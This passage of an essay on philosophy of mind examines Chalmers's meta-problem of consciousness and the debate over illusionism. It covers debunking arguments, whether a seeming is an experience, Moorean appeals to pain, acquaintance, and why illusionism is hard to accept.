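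Nobody can yet fully explain what people say about consciousness, but most of Dennett's opponents cannot use this as an argument against him. If physical processes explain all human behaviour, they also explain these statements, and Chalmers accepts this. The exceptions are opponents who believe that consciousness interferes with the brain in ways that follow no pattern.

### True beliefs with incomplete explanations

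The third step is much weaker than it looks. A physicist could in principle explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". You would still have good reason to believe in the table, because it is made of the particles she describes. Chalmers uses this example to show that something may play a part even if the explanation doesn't mention it. An explanation gives you reason to doubt a belief only if the thing believed in neither causes nor makes up anything in the explanation.

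Physicalists, who think that the mind is wholly physical, can easily use this reply. Papineau, who defends the orthodox version of physicalism, agrees with Chalmers that explaining our intuitions about consciousness is the key to the subject. If the woman's toothache is a process in her brain, then a neuroscientist who explains her complaint by describing that process has described the toothache, even without using that word. Illusionists answer that a brain process has none of the mysterious features that led philosophers to talk about qualia. Kammerer (2024), in *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, thinks that every plausible physicalist theory has to include some illusionism, and that some theories include so much that the difference between weak and strong illusionism is merely verbal. He prefers the strong version.

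The example of the table is harder for Chalmers, because he does not think that experience is physical. If experience accompanies brain processes but has no effects, the woman's complaint has the same causes whether or not she is in pain. People would make such a report equally often either way, so it is no evidence of pain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if she were right. Chalmers imagines a world in which the same brain processes come with pleasure, though everybody who has them complains of pain. Laws of nature that tie pain to the right processes would explain why our world is not like that, but then we seem lucky to have those laws.

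Chalmers therefore prefers the idea that consciousness itself has effects. Physics describes how particles behave and affect one another, and perhaps consciousness is what carries out some of that behaviour. A physical explanation of our reports would then be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the role of consciousness in causing them. This would answer the debunking argument, though Chalmers admits that nobody has yet shown how it could be true, and that a sense of coincidence remains.

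### Whether a seeming is an experience

The most common objection to illusionism is that it is self-refuting. If it seems to a woman that her tooth hurts, critics say, that seeming is already an experience. Dennett complained that people dismissed his whole theory by asking whose illusion it was supposed to be.

Chalmers rejects illusionism, but he does not think this objection works. A strong illusionist can say that an illusion is a false judgement and need not involve any experience. Most people judge that they see colour out to the edges of vision, and this judgement does not require an experience of colour there. Strong illusionists say the same about everything that people judge they experience. Their position is at least consistent, but the example gives it little support. People who are wrong about the edges of their vision still see colour in the middle, and we discovered the error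 by comparing the two. If all experience is an illusion, we have no genuine experience to use in such a comparison.

Both sides tend to use "seems" as if it had one meaning, though Schwitzgebel had already separated the judgement from the experience behind it. Anyone who says that a seeming is obviously an experience, or obviously just a judgement, is assuming an answer to whether there is anything behind the judgement.

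### Pain and acquaintance

Chalmers himself argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if it were true, nobody would. He models this argument on one by the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there are things outside the mind, on the grounds that we are more certain that our hands exist than we are of any philosophical argument that they don't.

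Illusionists agree that it is obvious that people feel pain, but say that the obvious can be false. Frankish opens *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to critics, with Conan Doyle's line that there is "nothing more deceptive than an obvious fact". Illusionism even predicts that people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts this prediction, but says that his evidence is the fact that people feel pain, not his own certainty about it. Kammerer (2021), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that nobody can show, without assuming that illusionism is false, that the premise that people feel pain has the kind of support it needs.

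Dennett could agree that people feel pain in the sense that they wince, lose sleep and want it to stop. Chalmers insists that something more than this is obvious, and would say so even of a pain he was managing to ignore. Kammerer is right that this is what they disagree about. Still, it is not unreasonable to reject an argument because its conclusion is incredible, as we do when a proof ends in 1 = 2 and we cannot yet find the mistake.

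Chalmers supports the premise by denying the fourth step, that we have no evidence for qualia besides our judgements. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. On his view, the woman's toothache itself justifies her belief that she has one, whatever caused the belief. She does not infer the ache from her judgement that she has it.

The zombie twin would also say that she was acquainted with her toothache, so illusionists ask how the woman knows that she is any better off. A believer in acquaintance can answer that a person who is awake is in a better position than someone who dreams that he is awake, although both would claim to be awake. This is a fair defence of the woman's right to her belief, but it doesn't help the investigator, who learns of her acquaintance with the ache only through another report. Even Levine, who defends qualia, wrote in 2019 that it is unclear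 how acquaintance can serve as data for a theory (quoted in Closer to Truth's *Meta Problem of Consciousness*).

Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, poses a challenge he calls the hard meta-problem. If scientists had explained all our intuitions about consciousness without mentioning consciousness itself, what could justify our continued confidence that it exists? He thinks any answer would require heavy metaphysical theorising. Chalmers's theory of acquaintance is such an answer, and people who find it plausible usually believe in qualia already.

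### An illusion that is hard to give up

Chalmers credits Kammerer with asking why illusionism is so hard to accept, which is a difficult question for illusionists. The two finned lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after we measure them, yet we readily accept that they are equal. But people who hear that their pains are illusions often can't see what the claim could mean. This is most likely because we normally think of an illusion as an experience that fails to match the world. That idea fits the lines, but when we apply it to experience itself, we end up imagining another experience.

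Such an explanation would help illusionists by showing why their view sounds absurd even if it is true. Kammerer has argued that two leading accounts of the illusion, by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and the philosopher Derk Pereboom, do not provide one. The explanation would not persuade opponents of illusionism, who can say that the idea of unreal pain makes no sense to us because pain is real.

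For this reason, White doubts in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that work on the meta-problem will help with the hard problem. Each of the main positions can explain why people find consciousness mysterious, and he sees no way to choose the correct explanation of a particular person's reports without first adopting one of the positions. If the woman says that her toothache has a quality she can't describe, the illusionist attributes her report to her brain misrepresenting its own state, and the believer in qualia attributes it to the quality itself.
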